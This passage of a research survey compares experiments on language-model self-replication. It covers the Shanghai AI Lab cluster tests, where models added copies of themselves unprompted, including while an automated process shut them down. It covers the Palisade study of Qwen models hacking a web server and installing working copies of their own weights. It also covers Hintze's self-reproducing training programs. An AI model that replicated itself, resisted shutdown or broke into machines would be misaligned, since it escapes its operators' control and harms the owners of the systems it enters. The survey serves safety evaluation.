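| 5 | Managing copies across many systems |

On this scale, Fudan's December 2024 test is at level 1 and its March 2025 test at level 2. A second scale grades persistence, meaning how well a copy survives attempts to remove it.

The scale is more useful than the published scores. Raizada and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks, all at level 2 or below on the scale, and combined the results into a score that rewards speed and low resource use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.76 despite passing only two tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five and scored 7.58. The hardest copying task required the agent's code to reach another container but did not require the copy to run there. The models came from different families, so the results can't be used to compare sizes.

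*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models' inclination to self-replicate, as distinct from their ability. The team at Shanghai AI Lab ran each model as a service on a cluster, a group of machines whose management software can start extra copies of a service on command. The team did not tell the model to replicate. In one setting, it had to restore normal response times under heavy load. In the other, it had to stay available while an automated process shut its copies down. The table gives the percentage of ten trials, with thinking mode on for Qwen3.

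| Model | Added copies under load | Added more than it needed | Added copies during the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

This is the only self-replication experiment with published rates for three sizes of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In the shutdown setting, the largest model in each family added copies more often than the next largest. Chance alone would produce the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and 70B in about 1% of experiments, and the gap between Qwen2.5 72B and 32B in fewer than 1%. Qwen3 8B, from a newer generation, added copies as often as Llama 3.1 405B with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

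These figures are weak evidence about models' ability to replicate, because the cluster's software did the copying and a single command counted as replication. Adding copies is also the correct response to heavy load, so Zhang and colleagues separately counted the trials in which a model added more than it needed. Llama 3.3 70B never added a copy under load, although the older Llama 3.1 70B did so in 70% of trials. In the Fudan tests, where the researchers gave an explicit instruction, Llama 3.3 did better than Llama 3.1. The cluster test therefore seems to measure a model's tendency to add copies at least as much as its ability to do so.

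In the shutdown setting, the working solution was to set up a separate service outside the one being removed. Among the Llama and Qwen models in the table, only Qwen3 32B did this, in one trial. The others that added copies put them where the automated process would remove them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to make copies is not the same as the ability to survive.

### Breaking into the target first

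All of these experiments gave the model access to the place where the copy would run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety organization Palisade Research did not provide that access. They told each model to break into a web server, find login details there, and install a working copy of itself. They tested four Qwen models from two generations. Alibaba labels these models with their total and active parameters, so Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters and uses 10 billion per token. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

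| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy | Copies per server controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% (50–76) | 19% (10–33) | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% (20–55) | 0% (0–13) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% (64–91) | 13% (5–29) | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% (44–71) | 33% (22–47) | 57% |

All four models could hack the server, but they differed greatly in how often they then copied themselves. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained control most often but made a working copy after only four of its 25 break-ins. Qwen3.6-27B did so after 16 of 28. Two models equally good at copying would show a difference that large about 0.4% of the time. A test of hacking alone would have ranked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B above Qwen3.6-27B.

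For most of the models, the copying stage went wrong early. The model that broke into a server was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B controlled 30 servers but started the second agent on only 15 of them. Qwen3.6-27B did so on 27 of 28, and its later failures came when it tried to run the copied model. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to transfers that timed out and to agents that ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Better scaffolding might fix both problems.

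Self-replication is also harder for large models in a way that other tests are not, because the model has to copy its own files to a machine that can run them. A small model has less to transfer and more machines that could host it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two H100 GPUs, so it can copy itself only to a machine with similar hardware. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, which rents for about $1–2 an hour, compared with $5–8 for the two H100s.

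The rates in the table exclude refusals. The 122B model refused 77 of 124 runs and the 27B refused 11 of 59. If refusals count as failures, the 122B's success rate falls to 7% and the 27B's to 27%. The models refused less often when the researchers presented the task as a hacking exercise or a safety evaluation.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make copies. They started Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from a machine that an earlier run had set up and gave it a new target with a different flaw. It produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. If each stage gets one attempt, the chance of completing all three is about 0.1% (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting from a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The researchers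 report one completed chain and give no success rate.

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one working copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. That takes more than three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33%, and about 17 at 6%. An attacker who can find enough suitable servers could therefore tolerate a low success rate, but nobody has tested the search for them. The researchers gave the model the server's address, and every server had enough GPU memory and disk space. Air and colleagues consider this search the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory, because few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs.

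The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, kept login details where the application could reach them, and had no defenses such as intrusion detection. But the researchers did not fine-tune the models or adapt the scaffolding to them, so a determined misuser might get higher success rates on the same servers.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Those models cannot copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4, but it copied a smaller model and used different scaffolding.

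No current threshold applies directly to these results. The March 2025 Fudan paper quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, which rated a model Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. The Palisade experiment covers only part of that criterion, because the Qwen models did not have to earn money or stay hidden. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, according to Air and colleagues, but reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026.

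### Size or generation

Only two of the four Qwen models differ in size but share a generation and type of architecture. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced nine working copies in 47 runs, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced none in 25. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The larger model was probably better, but the researchers ran it with different scaffolding (Codex CLI instead of Qwen Code CLI), so size may not be the only reason.

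Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are from different generations but have the same total and active parameters, and both ran on one A100 with the same scaffolding. The newer model gained control of the server in 81% of runs and the older one in 36%. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand experiments. The newer model also made four working copies while the older one made none, but a difference this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. One generation therefore raised the hacking success rate by 45 percentage points at a fixed size, compared with a 28-point difference between the 35B and 122B models in the older generation.

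In the newer generation, the model with fewer total parameters did better. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33% of runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 13%, a gap that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the 27B is dense, so it has nine times as many active parameters as the 35B. Across all four models, replication success rose with active parameters, from the two models with 3 billion to the one with 10 billion and then the one with 27 billion. Four models from two generations are too few to establish a rule, but these results are a reason not to assume that the model with the most total parameters is the most dangerous in its family.

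Qwen3.6-27B also had a higher success rate than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with less than a quarter of the total parameters. The intervals overlap widely, so chance could explain the difference. Even if the true rates were equal, a newer model that runs on one GPU would have caught up with an older one that needed two.

METR's time horizons would be a natural way to compare model sizes on autonomous work in general. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR does not appear to have published time horizons for two sizes of the same open-weight generation. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, a smaller model with a quarter of a larger model's time horizon would be about eight months behind it.

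### Programs that train new models

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) uses "self-replication" in a quite different sense. Hintze asked existing models to write a short program that trains a new, very small language model. When given a fixed phrase, the new model has to output the program that created it, and running that output trains the next generation. The model that writes the first program is not copied, so success shows skill at machine-learning programming, not an ability to escape to another machine.

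Hintze calls the program a genome because it passes from parent to offspring and picks up errors on the way. In the first working example, which has about 1.2 million parameters, roughly 14 of 20 offspring in each generation were exact copies. The rest contained errors that broke the program. Hintze is interested in whether such systems can evolve, which an exact copy of a weight file cannot.

Hintze tested which models could write a working genome. Each model got the same prompt and up to five rounds, with a report on what had gone wrong after each failure. A genome counted as working only if its offspring could also reproduce.

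| How Hintze ran the models | Models tested | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models, online | 9 | 5 |
| Open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, online | 7 | 2 (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) |
| Models of up to 30 billion parameters, on local hardware | 18 | 0 |

The results do not clearly support Hintze's suggestion that models small enough to run locally can't yet write the means of their own replication. Hintze compressed only the local models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have weakened them. At 4 bits, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B would take up only about 14 and 16 gigabytes, so they too could run on a good home computer, but nobody has tested whether they would still succeed in that form.

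Compression is less likely to explain the failure of gpt-oss-20b, another local model, because OpenAI released it with most of its parameters already at about 4 bits. But gpt-oss-20b was tested in only one conversation, as were Gemma 3 27B and the other larger local models. A model that usually succeeds half the time would have a 50% chance of failing a single test. Qwen3.8 27B failed its one conversation, even though the older, same-sized Qwen3.6 27B succeeded.

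The evidence is better for the smallest models, because Hintze gave each model with up to 8 billion parameters ten conversations. These models included Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B, Qwen3 from 0.6B to 8B, and Gemma 4 E4B. Each failed all ten, which makes a success rate above about 26% unlikely for any one of them. Gemma 4 is the only generation in which one size succeeded and another was tested in ten conversations. The 31B model wrote a working genome, while the compressed E4B never did.

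Hintze also tested whether a real language model could reproduce by teaching. Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest available, generated text to train a new model. The new model copied the genome almost exactly but learned only part of its parent's knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens and days of GPU time. Hintze considers this method technically and economically infeasible for larger models for now. Copying the weight file, as the Fudan and Palisade models did, takes far less computation.
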